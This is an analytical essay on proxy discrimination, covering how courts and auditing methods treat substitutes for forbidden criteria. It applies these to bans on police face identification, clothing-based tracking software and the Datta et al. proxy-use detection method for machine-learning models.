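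Hellman's test has trouble with Facebook Group, the case she uses to introduce the statistical account. It isn't obvious that charging people more for joining a support group, or for having a gene, demeans them. Prince and Schwarcz list other aims of anti-discrimination laws, including spreading risks across society and not discouraging valuable behaviour. If the law protects genetic information so that people won't avoid tests, it should probably treat the support group the same way, because charging people more for joining would similarly deter them from seeking help. The disagreement is about the purpose of the protection, which fits Hellman's general argument, but her own theory of that purpose gives no clear answer.

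Johnson could reply that a normative definition explains too little. If "proxy" only means "should be treated as $S$", then calling a ZIP code a proxy can't be a reason for treating it that way. On Johnson's theory, the reason is that the ZIP code carries past discrimination into the present decision. Hellman objects that Johnson finds her theory by consulting cases that feel "morally dubious", and so may be describing a normative concept after all. But Johnson defends this method only as a fallible guide to where a real connection exists, and a doctor who looks for injuries where a patient feels pain isn't defining injury as pain. The objection would be stronger if Johnson had no independent account of the connection, but she explains it by the chain of causes.

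In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2020) consider a sentencing tool that lacks data on race but finds a perfect proxy for it. They likewise argue that whether using the proxy is as wrong as explicit racial profiling depends on why discrimination is wrong. In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) propose that some algorithmic cases are a third form of discrimination, so courts would not have to classify them as direct or indirect.

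### From forbidden grounds to forbidden results

All these accounts concern a forbidden ground for a decision. A lender may refuse a loan, but not because of race, and a ZIP code can replace race only by carrying information about it. A ban on face identification instead forbids a result, that of establishing who someone is from their face. A jacket can replace the face even though it reveals nothing about the distance between its wearer's eyes, because both help to pick out the person. A ban that covered only features that correlate with faces would miss most of what a tracking program uses.

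The statistical test can be adapted by replacing $S$ with the person's identity. An operator who already knew who appeared in every clip would have no use for a jacket search across cameras, since she wanted the jacket only to find the same person again. The search would also become worthless if the people were shuffled among the clips. A clothing shop that counts the coats it sells to decide how many to stock does not depend on identity in this way, because the count would stay the same if the customers' names were shuffled among the sales.

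Many uses fall between these two. A supermarket might match shoppers' clothes at the entrance and the till to measure how long they wait. The match is useful only because it links two images of one person, so the queue timer fails the test just as the police search does, even though it needs no names and the shop could delete each match within the hour. The pattern searches in Flock's OS Investigate, described earlier, seem at first to pass. A search for cars that visited three shops in three days selects them by behaviour, and the number plate then identifies the owner. A test that examined each feature separately would approve the pattern search and fault only the plate.

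Intentions don't sort these cases much better. Veritone's chief executive said Track came from asking how to help police who may not track faces, so judged by intention, Track is a substitute by design. But another company could sell identical software for finding lost children, and a police department could buy it for the same purpose as Track. The department's intention seems more relevant than the seller's, but it may be hard to prove, because a department can always say it needs the software for suspects whose faces are hidden.

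The historical account doesn't apply directly to clothing, since no injustice made a person's coat distinguish them. But Johnson's broader idea, that what a system represents depends on how it came to work as it does, suggests checking how the software was trained. Developers train person re-identification networks on images labelled by person, so the numbers these networks produce are about individuals in a way that the output of a coat counter, trained on types of garment, is not. Regulators could often establish this from the training records, whatever the company says its product is for. The check would miss a general model like CLIP, which learns from captions but which an operator can still use to find one person.

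Hellman's two questions, what discrimination is and why the law protects race, are easier to adapt. A lawmaker has to ask what identification is, and in particular whether linking images without a name is enough. The lawmaker also has to ask why anyone wanted to forbid face identification.

Her approach also makes disputes about definitions somewhat less important. She gives the example of an employer who rejects everyone who uses a wheelchair. Wheelchair use might be part of disability or a proxy for it, but if both deserve the same treatment, nobody needs to decide which. Veritone's claim that body size isn't biometric data raises a similar question. Whether body size is a biometric feature or only works like one doesn't matter morally, but it is decisive under a statute that uses the word "biometric".

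### Why forbid face identification?

People who want to ban face identification have different reasons, and the same substitute can be objectionable for one reason and harmless for another.

One reason for the ban is to protect anonymity in public. People walking through a city expect strangers to see them, but they don't expect anyone to compile a record of where they went. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, for example, warned of continuous government monitoring. On this view, a jacket search that follows someone from a demonstration to their front door does what the ban was meant to stop, and the law should treat it as face identification even if no name appears on the screen. The case for treating a record of number plates this way may be even stronger, since it covers months. The queue timer is much less worrying if the shop really deletes its matches, because a link between an entrance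 and a till that lasts an hour reveals almost nothing about anybody's life.

Another reason to ban face identification is error and bias. The same ordinance warned that face recognition would worsen racial injustice, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that, when comparing pairs of photographs, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Someone who objects on these grounds has no reason to object to a substitute that makes few mistakes and spreads them evenly across groups. On this view, we have to measure the jacket search's errors before we can say whether it is a proxy. There is reason for suspicion, because it uses skin tone to tell people apart and tends to confuse people in common clothes, and the second problem could affect workers or pupils in uniform most.

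These two reasons can support opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If a new version of Track halves its false matches, people who worry about wrongful arrests should object to it less, but people who worry about anonymity should object more, because the police can now follow more people reliably. A test of accuracy can't settle whether the program is a proxy for face identification until the lawmaker has chosen between preventing wrongful arrests and protecting anonymity, or ranked the two aims.

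A third reason is that people can't replace their face as they can a stolen password. Illinois gave a similar reason for its 2008 law on biometric data. By this reasoning, gait and body shape are proxies, at least over a few years. License plates fall in between, since drivers can change cars but seldom do. A jacket isn't a proxy, because its owner can take it off, but that argument is weaker for people who wear the same coat all winter or don't know that cameras are matching clothes.

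Hellman's conclusion, that a normative proxy should be treated as the protected trait, also has harsher effects here than in discrimination law. A court that classifies a ZIP code as race then asks whether the lender can justify using it. A near-complete ban on face recognition has no such second stage, so classifying jacket matching as face identification would forbid it, even when an officer is looking for a missing child in a red coat. A lawmaker could limit which substitutes count as face identification, for instance to searches that run across many cameras or keep their results, or could let police justify particular uses of a substitute while allowing no such justification for face recognition.

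## How courts treat evasion by substitute

Judges have been deciding for more than a century when a substitute counts as the forbidden thing. The cases discussed here concern voting, jobs, housing, a swimming pool and phone records, and none involved a ban on face identification. A court applying such a ban would start with its wording, and a later section compares the wording of existing statutes. A lawmaker who wants a ban to cover substitutes can borrow tests from these cases, and six of those tests give noticeably different answers. To compare them, suppose that a city forbids its police to identify people by their faces, and the police then buy a clothing search like Track.

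### Rules with no other explanation

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. In 1910 Oklahoma amended its constitution to require voters to be able to read and write any section of it. The requirement exempted men who had been entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1866, men who had lived abroad on that date, and the descendants of both. Illiterate white men could therefore nearly always vote. As of 1900, only 57 of Oklahoma's 55,684 African Americans met the 1866 standard, according to Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*.

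Lawyers for two election officials argued that this "grandfather clause" applied to all races alike and that courts should not examine the state's motives. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Guinn and Beal v. United States* (1915). The judges accepted that the clause did not expressly exclude anyone by race, but held that the standard "inherently brings that result into existence". They found no reason to choose a date before the Fifteenth Amendment other than to avoid the amendment. The federal government's lawyers pointed out that a date of 1871 would have removed the problem, because by then Black men had the right to vote. The Court also struck down the literacy test, which would have been lawful by itself, because Oklahoma had expressly said that the exempt men should never have to take it.

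Oklahoma tried again with a 1916 statute that automatically kept on the register everyone who had voted in 1914, when the grandfather clause was still in force. Everyone else who was qualified had to register within twelve days or permanently lose the vote, though people who had been ill or away had about two months. When officials refused to register a Black citizen in 1934, he sued them for $5,000. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), holding that the Fifteenth Amendment nullifies "sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination". The new statute preserved the old exclusion without mentioning 1866, because it relied on a list that the exclusion had produced.

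In Gomillion v. Lightfoot (1960), the substitute was a new city boundary. Alabama's legislature had changed Tuskegee from a square into a 28-sided figure, which removed all but four or five of the city's 400 Black voters and no white voters. The opinion, reprinted in Oregon State University's *Voting Rights*, took these facts from the complaint because there had been no trial. The justices wrote that the facts, if true, amounted almost to "a mathematical demonstration" that the legislature's only concern was to separate voters by race. The state's lawyers had never suggested any other purpose for the boundary.

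A court using this test would probably allow the clothing search. Police have ordinary reasons to search by clothing, for instance when a suspect has covered his face, and cities without a ban buy Track too. The court would reject cruder workarounds, such as a program that cut the nose out of every picture and matched the rest of the face. It might also reject a scheme similar to the 1916 statute, in which police identified thousands of people by their faces before the ban and afterwards used clothing to keep track of them. The clothing search would then prolong the use of identifications that the city no longer allows.

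This test puts few lawful tools at risk, because one genuine alternative purpose is normally enough to save them. For the same reason, it misses learned proxies. A lender whose program picks out certain postcodes can always explain that those postcodes predict repayment. The judges in *Guinn* avoided asking what Oklahoma's legislators privately wanted, but they inferred a purpose from the lack of any other explanation.

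### Proof of purpose

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens one group more than another. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee generally forbids only disparate treatment, so a person who challenges a neutral rule under it has to prove a discriminatory purpose.

In Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp. (1977), a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated, low-cost housing. The Supreme Court held that an unequal effect was not enough by itself to make the refusal unconstitutional, and listed other evidence that could reveal a racial purpose: the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, and what officials said at the time. The developer had too little of this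 evidence. Even if the developer had proved that race was one motive, the village could have won by proving that it would have refused anyway.

Two years later the Court decided Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney, the case about veterans mentioned in the previous section. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score in one exam but came sixth on the list, behind five male veterans. Hellman notes that 97.7% of American veterans were men at the time. The legislators must have known whom the preference would exclude, but the Court upheld it on the grounds that they had adopted it "in spite of" its effect on women, not "because of" it.

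For the clothing search, a court would check the police department's records to see whether officers asked for the program in the week after the ban, skipped the usual purchasing rules, or told the council they needed a replacement for face recognition. Under *Feeney*, even if the department knew the program would also replace face searches, that would not be enough to prove it meant to evade the ban. A court would therefore probably accept the explanation that officers need the program for suspects whose faces are hidden.

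The same software could therefore be lawful in one city and unlawful in the next. That may be right if the aim is to punish bad faith, but a department's good intentions do not help the person being followed.

Purpose is even harder to find when a program has learned the substitute by itself. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists the people whose intent might count: those whose past decisions became the training data, the developers and testers, and the users. All of them may be blameless. In 2015 Amazon discovered that an experimental program for screening CVs marked down women. According to the chapter, even an employer that notices such a pattern and does nothing may not have discriminated intentionally in the constitutional sense.

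A test of purpose can also reach conduct that many people think harmless or good. The attorney general's July 2025 guidance to federal agencies, as quoted by Hellman, lists "cultural competence", "lived experience" and the targeting of particular places among the neutral criteria that can serve as unlawful proxies. On this reading, a university may recruit in a district because its schools are good, but not because of its racial makeup. The guidance doesn't bind the courts, and Hellman describes the law as unsettled. *Feeney* requires an intention to select by race or sex, but leaves open whether that intention is always enough.

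### Traits that cannot come apart

In November 1985 Mr and Mrs James, both aged 61, went swimming at a leisure centre run by Eastleigh Borough Council in England. She got in free and he paid 75 pence, because the council gave free entry to everyone of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council meant to help people who had probably retired, and it had no hostility towards men.

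In 1990 the House of Lords ruled for Mr James by three votes to two. The majority asked whether he would have had to pay if he had been a woman, and found that he would not. The council's motive was irrelevant because Parliament had built sex into the pension age. Among people aged 60 to 64, the only age group in which the rule treated men and women differently, every woman had reached pension age and no man had.

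An American appeals court accepted a looser fit between proxy and protected trait in McWright v. Alexander (1992). McWright, who could not bear children because of polio, said her employer had refused her leave to care for an adopted baby. The court held that employers cannot use a technically neutral category to evade a ban on intentional discrimination. It gave the example of an employer who sacked everyone with grey hair, which would in substance be sacking people for their age, even though a few young people have grey hair.

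In Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing a worker to avoid paying his pension was not in itself age discrimination, though it broke a different law. The company had fired Walter Biggins, who was 62, a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years' service needed for a pension. Older workers tend to have served longer, but an employer can count years of service while ignoring age, since someone hired at 25 qualifies at 35 and someone hired at 60 does not qualify until 70. The Court added that an employer could still be liable if it used pension status because it assumed that such workers were old, so the employer's purpose still matters.

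Mr James's test could be applied to the clothing search by putting the suspect's jacket on someone of similar build and seeing whom the program follows. If it follows the jacket, a court could say, as in *Hazen Paper*, that clothing and identity are distinct. If it still follows the suspect after he has changed clothes, as models trained on people in different outfits aim to do, it is responding to something much closer to the person. Gait and body shape are tied to identity much as grey hair is tied to age.

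A rule based on fit is easier to apply than one based on purpose, because anyone can test the fit, and it can catch a learned proxy without proof of intent. But judges disagree about how close the fit must be, as the vote in the *James* case shows. The rule also works awkwardly when police search crowds. A jacket singles out one person best among the few thousand people in a station during one afternoon, and worst across a city over a year. A court that measured the fit each time would therefore be strictest about short searches, although people who want anonymity in public worry more about long ones.

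### Unequal results without intent

Until 1965 Duke Power, an electricity company, employed Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, only in the lowest-paid department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the higher-paid departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high school diploma. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. A federal agency had found that in one case 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

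In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the company's job requirements, which included a diploma, were unlawful regardless of its intent because it had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. White employees without diplomas were already doing the work well. The decision created disparate impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII, the job discrimination statute, in 1991. A worker must first show that a practice burdens a protected group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by showing that it refused to adopt a less harmful alternative.

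This test suits learned proxies best because results are much easier to observe than intentions. In a 2022 lawsuit against Meta, for example, the federal government said that Facebook's software had disproportionately shown housing advertisements for mostly Black ZIP codes to Black users and those for mostly white ZIP codes to white users. The government also pleaded intentional discrimination, but Meta settled by adding a second program that rebalances who sees the advertisements, according to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*. Among the 75 state and federal AI bills counted in that chapter, regulating a system's results was the most common approach to bias.

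A developer can usually argue that its program is a business necessity, because it designed the program to predict something the business needs. Correcting unequal results may itself be unlawful. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial gaps in the scores.

The US government has since abandoned much of its disparate impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about job discrimination, told staff to close its disparate impact cases by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unjustified racial effects in programmes that receive its money. Federal regulators of lending and housing also moved to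 drop the doctrine. After these changes and the July memorandum, the federal government looks for deliberately chosen proxies and mostly ignores unintended ones.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII, and a 2015 Supreme Court decision allows similar claims about housing. At least one federal court has held that a company selling AI hiring software can be liable as the employer's agent. Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected traits. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025.

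Policing is less well covered. Many police departments receive Justice Department grants, so the rules applied to them until their repeal, but individuals could not enforce those rules in court after a 2001 Supreme Court ruling. If a clothing search wrongly picked out Black pedestrians more often than white ones, a federal claim would now generally need proof of intent to discriminate.

If courts applied an effect test to the city's ban rather than to race, they would compare what the police can learn from the clothing search with what they could have learned from face identification. On the evidence so far, the two are close in a station but far apart across a city, so the result would depend on where officers used the program. It would be hard to know in advance what is allowed, because someone would have to measure the program first. The test would also initially catch many ordinary tools,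 including number plate searches, though the justification stage could then allow good uses, such as the search for a missing child.

### Facts that give away other facts

European data protection law gives extra protection to certain kinds of information, including a person's health and sexual orientation. In Case C-184/20, the head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania refused to file a declaration of his private interests, part of which the state's ethics commission would have published online. The declaration had to include the name of his spouse or partner, and a reader could usually deduce his sexual orientation from the name, though the form had no question about it.

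The EU's Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner counted as processing sensitive data, because someone could work out the person's sexual orientation from it by comparison or deduction. The Lithuanian ethics commission's purpose in publishing such names did not matter. In October 2024 the Court applied similar reasoning to online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell. The orders were health data even though the buyer might have wanted the medicine for someone else, since a certain degree of probability was enough.

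By analogy, the city would treat any record from which someone could work out a person's identity as if it were a face match. The clothing search and a learned proxy would both be covered, because the test doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The difficulty is deciding how probable the deduction has to be. In the invented town of 100,000 from an earlier section, an observer with a complete list of what every resident looks like and is wearing would guess correctly less than 1% of the time from sex, height, build and hair. Adding the jacket raises this to about 37%, and adding the bag raises it to about 94%, so the same camera footage would become forbidden data when an officer noted down the bag.

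A strict version of the test would cover nearly every detailed record about people, including a shop's queue timer and a detective's notebook. European law addresses this by allowing exceptions, such as explicit consent, and a ban that used the same test would need its own exceptions. The test also depends on what other information an observer holds, so a record that is harmless today could become sensitive when somebody else publishes a list of names.

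### Many harmless records together

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), police investigating a series of robberies of Radio Shack stores had obtained phone company records showing which antennas Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records gave about 101 locations a day, each placing him only within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. A single record would seldom have revealed much. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a Fourth Amendment search, which normally requires a warrant, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period might be exempt.

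That question reached the Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police could not identify him from surveillance footage. They obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied locations without names for 19 users. Officers chose nine of them and received two hours of movements for each, including movements outside the area. They then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The location records served the same purpose as a face match, because police used them to narrow a small group of users whom Google could then name.

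In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining location records was a search even though they covered only two hours. The majority said that brief records can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the government was choosing its two hours from a complete store of records. The government's lawyers had proposed that a period of some hours should not count as a search, and the majority asked whether that period would restart after lunch. Since *Chatrie*, the question is how much officials could reconstruct from the records rather than how much they took. This idea is useful for regulating video archives, because a clothing search also lets police decide afterwards whom to follow.

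However, it is uncertain whether *Chatrie* covers such an archive. The Supreme Court distinguished an older case, in which police had followed a car with a radio beeper, partly because the car had stayed on public roads, whereas phones go into homes and doctors' offices. Street cameras mostly don't record inside those places. In *Carpenter*, the Court also said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the reasoning, asked why two hours of digital tracking should be a search when an officer could tail the man for as long without a warrant. His question is even harder to answer when police track someone by a coat worn in the street. The majority's best reply is that no police force could ever have tailed everybody in case one of them became a suspect.

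The closest precedent is a 2021 ruling by the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and nearby states. Baltimore's police had hired a company to photograph most of the city from planes in daylight and keep the pictures for 45 days. People appeared as dots, with no visible faces or clothes. The court held, by eight votes to seven, that using the pictures was a search because police could identify people from their movements and other records. If that reasoning stands, searching a city's cameras for someone by their clothing should also count as a search, at least when the footage covers days.

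NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that *Chatrie* may also affect other searches of large databases for an unknown suspect, such as demands for the names of everyone who typed a certain phrase into Google. Searching all of a city's footage for a red coat is the same kind of search. Google can no longer answer requests like the one in *Chatrie*, because in July 2025 it began keeping location records on users' devices. The police can still seek location data from other companies that collect it, but the ruling would normally require a warrant there too.

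The aggregation test interferes less with lawful uses than the other tests based on results, because police can go ahead if they have a warrant or face an emergency such as a missing child. It is less clear how much protection a warrant gives. Justice Jackson noted that the officers had initially asked for the fuller records of all 19 people and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so it would not stop a shop or a landlord from running the same software.

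### A substitute that nobody chose

The tests differ most when nobody set out to get round a ban. Suppose the city's transit agency trains a program to predict which passengers will jump the ticket barriers, and blurs every face in the training footage. The program becomes accurate partly by recognising people who have jumped before, from their coats and the way they walk, although no engineer designed it to recognise anyone. The table applies each test to this program and to the police department's clothing search, as if the city had written that test into the ban.

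| Test | What a court must find | The police clothing search | The transit program | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent evasion | The tool makes sense only as a way round the ban | Probably allowed | Missed | One genuine alternative purpose saves almost anything |
| Purpose | Officials chose it because it replaces face identification | Depends on the department's records | Missed | The same software is lawful in one city and not in another |
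| Inseparable traits | The substitute follows the person almost as closely as a face would | Allowed if it follows the jacket | Caught if it relies mainly on gait | Disputes about how close is close enough |
| Effect | It achieves much the same result without a good justification | Caught in small crowds, unless justified | Caught if it reliably recognises people | Nobody knows the answer until someone measures |
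| Inference | Someone could deduce identity from the data | Caught | Probably caught | Covers nearly every detailed record |
| Aggregation | Officials can reconstruct people's movements from a large store | Unsettled on public streets | Depends on how much footage the agency keeps | Delay while police get a warrant |

Four of the six can reach the transit program without proof of a guilty mind, but only if somebody discovers that it recognises people. The agency's accuracy figures would show how well the program predicts, but not whether it does so by recognising people. To find out, the agency would have to compare the program's predictions for passengers whose earlier journeys are in its data with its predictions for passengers who behave the same way but whose journeys are not.

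## Finding a proxy inside a program

An auditor who suspects that the transit agency's program recognises people by their coats has to examine the steps it takes to reach its predictions. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use precisely enough for another program to search for it. Under this definition, a program uses a proxy for protected information $Z$ if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with $Z$ and affects the output.

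The goal is for a company's programs to "simulate ignorance" of $Z$. A retailer with years of purchase records can probably work out which customers are pregnant, and no audit can remove that ability, but the retailer's programs can still behave as if it didn't know.

### Four retailers

The retail example comes from Target, an American department store chain that drew criticism in 2012 for using purchases to predict which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. Datta and colleagues imagine four variations on this case.

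An explicit retailer reads pregnancy status from its pharmacy's prescription records. An inferring retailer has no such records, so it advertises to people who buy products that suggest pregnancy, such as prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion. A harmless retailer selects buyers of a mixture of products, some associated with pregnancy and some with its absence, so its selection is unrelated to pregnancy. A masking retailer works out who is pregnant from purchases, but also sends baby adverts to other customers who seldom look at adverts, to hide what it is doing.

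Suppose every customer buys one of four equally popular products. Only pregnant customers buy vitamins or lotion, and only the others buy wine or tents. Half of each group looks at adverts. The harmless retailer advertises to people who bought vitamins or wine. The masking retailer advertises to pregnant customers who look at adverts and to other customers who don't, so half of each group receives baby adverts. The table's scale runs from 0, meaning no relationship, to 1, meaning that each thing determines the other.

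| Retailer | Link between adverts and pregnancy | Link between the key step inside the program and pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 | 1 |
| Inferring | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 |
| Masking | 0 | 1 |

Someone who compared only the adverts with the customers' pregnancies would clear the harmless and masking retailers alike.

### Measuring association and influence

The scale in the table is the measure that Datta and colleagues use for association. If $X$ is the result of an intermediate step, then

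$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

Here $H(X,Z)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify both $X$ and $Z$. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for someone who knows $X$, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the same quantity with $X$ and $Z$ swapped.

Suppose a camera program watches four people who appear equally often, and $Z$ is the person's identity, which is worth two bits.

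| What the program has at some step | $H(X \mid Z)$ | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $H(X,Z)$ | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label that separates all four people | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A label that merges two of them | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Raw footage, with four equally likely variants per person | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

The footage determines who the person is, as the first label does. It scores only 0.5 because knowing the person's identity doesn't reveal which of the four variants the camera recorded. Real footage varies far more, with light, posture and angle. With 20 bits of variation per person, it would score 2/22, or about 0.09.

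If the measure counted only how well $X$ predicts $Z$, raw footage would be a perfect proxy for identity, so every program that takes in footage would contain one, including a supermarket's queue timer or a head counter. Datta and colleagues point out that, given enough input features, the inputs of almost any model will predict a protected trait. A one-way test would therefore forbid most machine learning. The two-way test detects a step that has separated the information about $Z$ from everything else.

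In camera systems, the template that re-identification software computes from a picture also changes a little with every picture, so it would score low even though its only purpose is to tell people apart. An auditor would need to test a later step where the software compares two templates and decides whether they show the same person.

The choice of $Z$ matters just as much. Suppose a program raises a flag for one wanted man in a town of 100,000 people who appear equally often. If $Z$ is whether the person in the picture is that man, the flag is a perfect proxy for $Z$. But if $Z$ is the identity of whoever is in the picture, the flag's association with $Z$ is about 0.00001, so an auditor who used the town's full list of names as $Z$ would miss a program built to follow one person.

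The influence of an intermediate step is how often the final output changes when one random person's result for that step is replaced with another random person's and everything else stays the same. For the masking retailer, the replacement changes the pregnancy result half the time, and each change reverses the decision about the adverts, so the influence is 0.5.

A program has $(\epsilon, \delta)$-proxy use if some step in it has an association of at least $\epsilon$ and an influence of at least $\delta$. Someone has to choose the two thresholds.

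### Why outputs are not enough

Datta and colleagues first looked for a definition that depended only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Their Theorem 1 proves that no such definition can meet four requirements that all seem reasonable:

1. Explicit use: if $Z$ is an input and changing it can change the output, the program uses $Z$.
2. Preprocessing: a program that uses $Z$ still does so if it calculates one of its inputs from the others instead of reading it, provided the calculated value is always the same.
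3. Dummy inputs: adding or removing an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
4. Independence: if the inputs carry no information about $Z$, the program doesn't use $Z$.

The proof needs only two separate coin tosses, $X$ and $Z$, and a variable $Y$ that records whether they differ. A program reads $Y$ and $Z$ and reports whether those two differ. Changing $Z$ changes the report, so the program uses $Z$. Suppose the program also receives $X$ but ignores it, and then calculates $Y$ from $X$ and $Z$ instead of reading it. By the dummy-input and preprocessing requirements, it still uses $Z$.

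But in this version $Z$ cancels out, and the program simply reports $X$:

$$(X \oplus Z) \oplus Z = X$$

where $\oplus$ is 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match. Since $Z$ no longer affects anything, we can remove it as a dummy input. The program that remains reads $X$ and reports $X$. According to the first three requirements it uses $Z$, but $X$ is independent of $Z$, so according to the fourth it doesn't.

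The first and last programs in this chain give the same output for everyone. An inspector who sees only the outputs cannot tell them apart, even though one reads the protected information and the other never receives any trace of it.

This limits any ban that relies on outputs alone. Checking outputs works when the forbidden result appears there, such as a person's name, but works badly when a program recognises people in order to produce some other output, as the transit program does. A regulator who compares the outputs for different groups, for instance, drops the explicit-use requirement. She would clear a retailer that read pregnancy status from prescriptions, as long as it masked its adverts well.

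Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying the requirements to the program's text, so two programs with identical behaviour can be judged differently. Suppose the masking retailer rewrites its program as four separate rules, one for each kind of customer who gets adverts, such as "bought vitamins and looks at adverts". The same people receive the same adverts, but no step now separates pregnant customers from the rest. The part of the program most closely associated with pregnancy, the two rules about vitamins and lotion taken together, has an association of 0.21, compared with 1 before the rewrite.

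Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the masking retailer, but it could also catch the harmless one. If the harmless retailer's code checks for vitamins and wine separately, the check for vitamins also scores 0.21 and has the same influence (0.31) as the masking retailer's two rules.

### Detection and repair

The detection program calculates the association with $Z$ and the influence on the output of every expression in the audited program, and returns the expressions for which both exceed their thresholds. It works on decision trees, collections of such trees, lists of rules and linear models. Datta and colleagues prove that it finds every case their definition covers. The running time grows in proportion to the size of a decision tree, but the number of groupings of terms in a linear model grows exponentially with the number of terms.

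A person then judges each expression, because not every proxy is objectionable. If the person rejects one, a repair program tries replacing that expression, or one close to it, with a constant. Among the replacements that bring the association or the influence below the threshold, it keeps the one that reduces accuracy least. Detection and repair repeat until no rejected proxy remains.

In their main experiment, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict high incomes from US census data on about 48,000 adults. When they removed marital status, the tree used "relationship status", a near equivalent. When they removed that too, the retrained tree combined age, sex and capital losses into a weaker proxy for marital status. Deleting all three inputs would have removed useful information from the model, so they repaired only the expression that combined them and left most of the tree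 unchanged.

Other cases show why a person has to make the final judgement. A model for targeting contraceptive adverts, trained on a 1987 Indonesian survey, used low education as a proxy for religion, and Datta and colleagues thought this might be a concern. A model that predicted school failure used short study hours as a proxy for drinking alcohol, which they considered acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades.

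The researchers also planted a proxy by inserting a tree that predicts alcohol use into a tree that predicts grades. The detector found it every time. After repair, the share of predictions that matched the original model fell linearly as the planted proxy's influence rose, so removing weak proxies changed few predictions. But a complete inserted tree is the easiest kind of proxy to find. The method can miss many different expressions that each have a weak influence but a strong one together, and a learned proxy may well take this form.

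The companion paper *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) applies the method to the firefighters' promotion exam in *Ricci*. The rule as a whole had an association with race of 0.044, while the parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. The paper treats this as a sign that the combined rule masked a stronger association within it. With only 118 firefighters, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

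### What the auditor needs

The auditor needs the program, a representative set of data, and the protected information about the people in it. As with erasing a trait from data, the company may not have the protected information, and the auditor would then have to infer it. Datta and colleagues argue that this is defensible because an auditor's purpose differs from an advertiser's. The problem is worse with a ban on face identification. To check whether a program recognises passengers, the auditor needs footage in which she already knows who each person is, and the quickest way to label it would be face recognition.

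Datta and colleagues assume that the company doesn't try to evade the audit. The companion paper says that someone can deliberately defeat the method, and the masking retailer's rewritten rules are one way to do it. The method therefore suits a developer checking its own model, or a regulator examining a company whose model has learned a proxy by accident. It gives much less protection against a company that wants to replace a banned function and can write its program to evade the audit.

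The data must also reflect reality, because the detector will miss a proxy that exists in the world but not in the sample, and nobody will review the case.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use in law

Lawyers draw a similar distinction. In EU law, a company can often justify indirect discrimination but almost never direct discrimination, so it matters which kind a proxy falls under. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests for the clearest cases of direct discrimination by algorithm. The first, proxy capacity, is met if a criterion is inextricably linked to a protected trait. The second, proxy use, is met if the criterion significantly influenced how the person was treated, even if it was not the main cause.

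For capacity, British courts require that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected trait, as in Mr James's swimming pool case. The EU's Court of Justice is somewhat less strict. In 2021 it held that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though someone might wear a large sign for purely political reasons. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the courts look for something close to a fixed rule connecting the criterion and the trait, and that a statistical tendency isn't enough.

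This differs from the score Datta and colleagues use. Suppose 30% of women and 20% of men in a town had reached pension age. Their score for the association between pension status and sex would be about 0.005, which is below any sensible threshold. Among people aged 60 to 64, it would be 1. An audit of the whole town would therefore miss the discrimination that Mr James proved in court.

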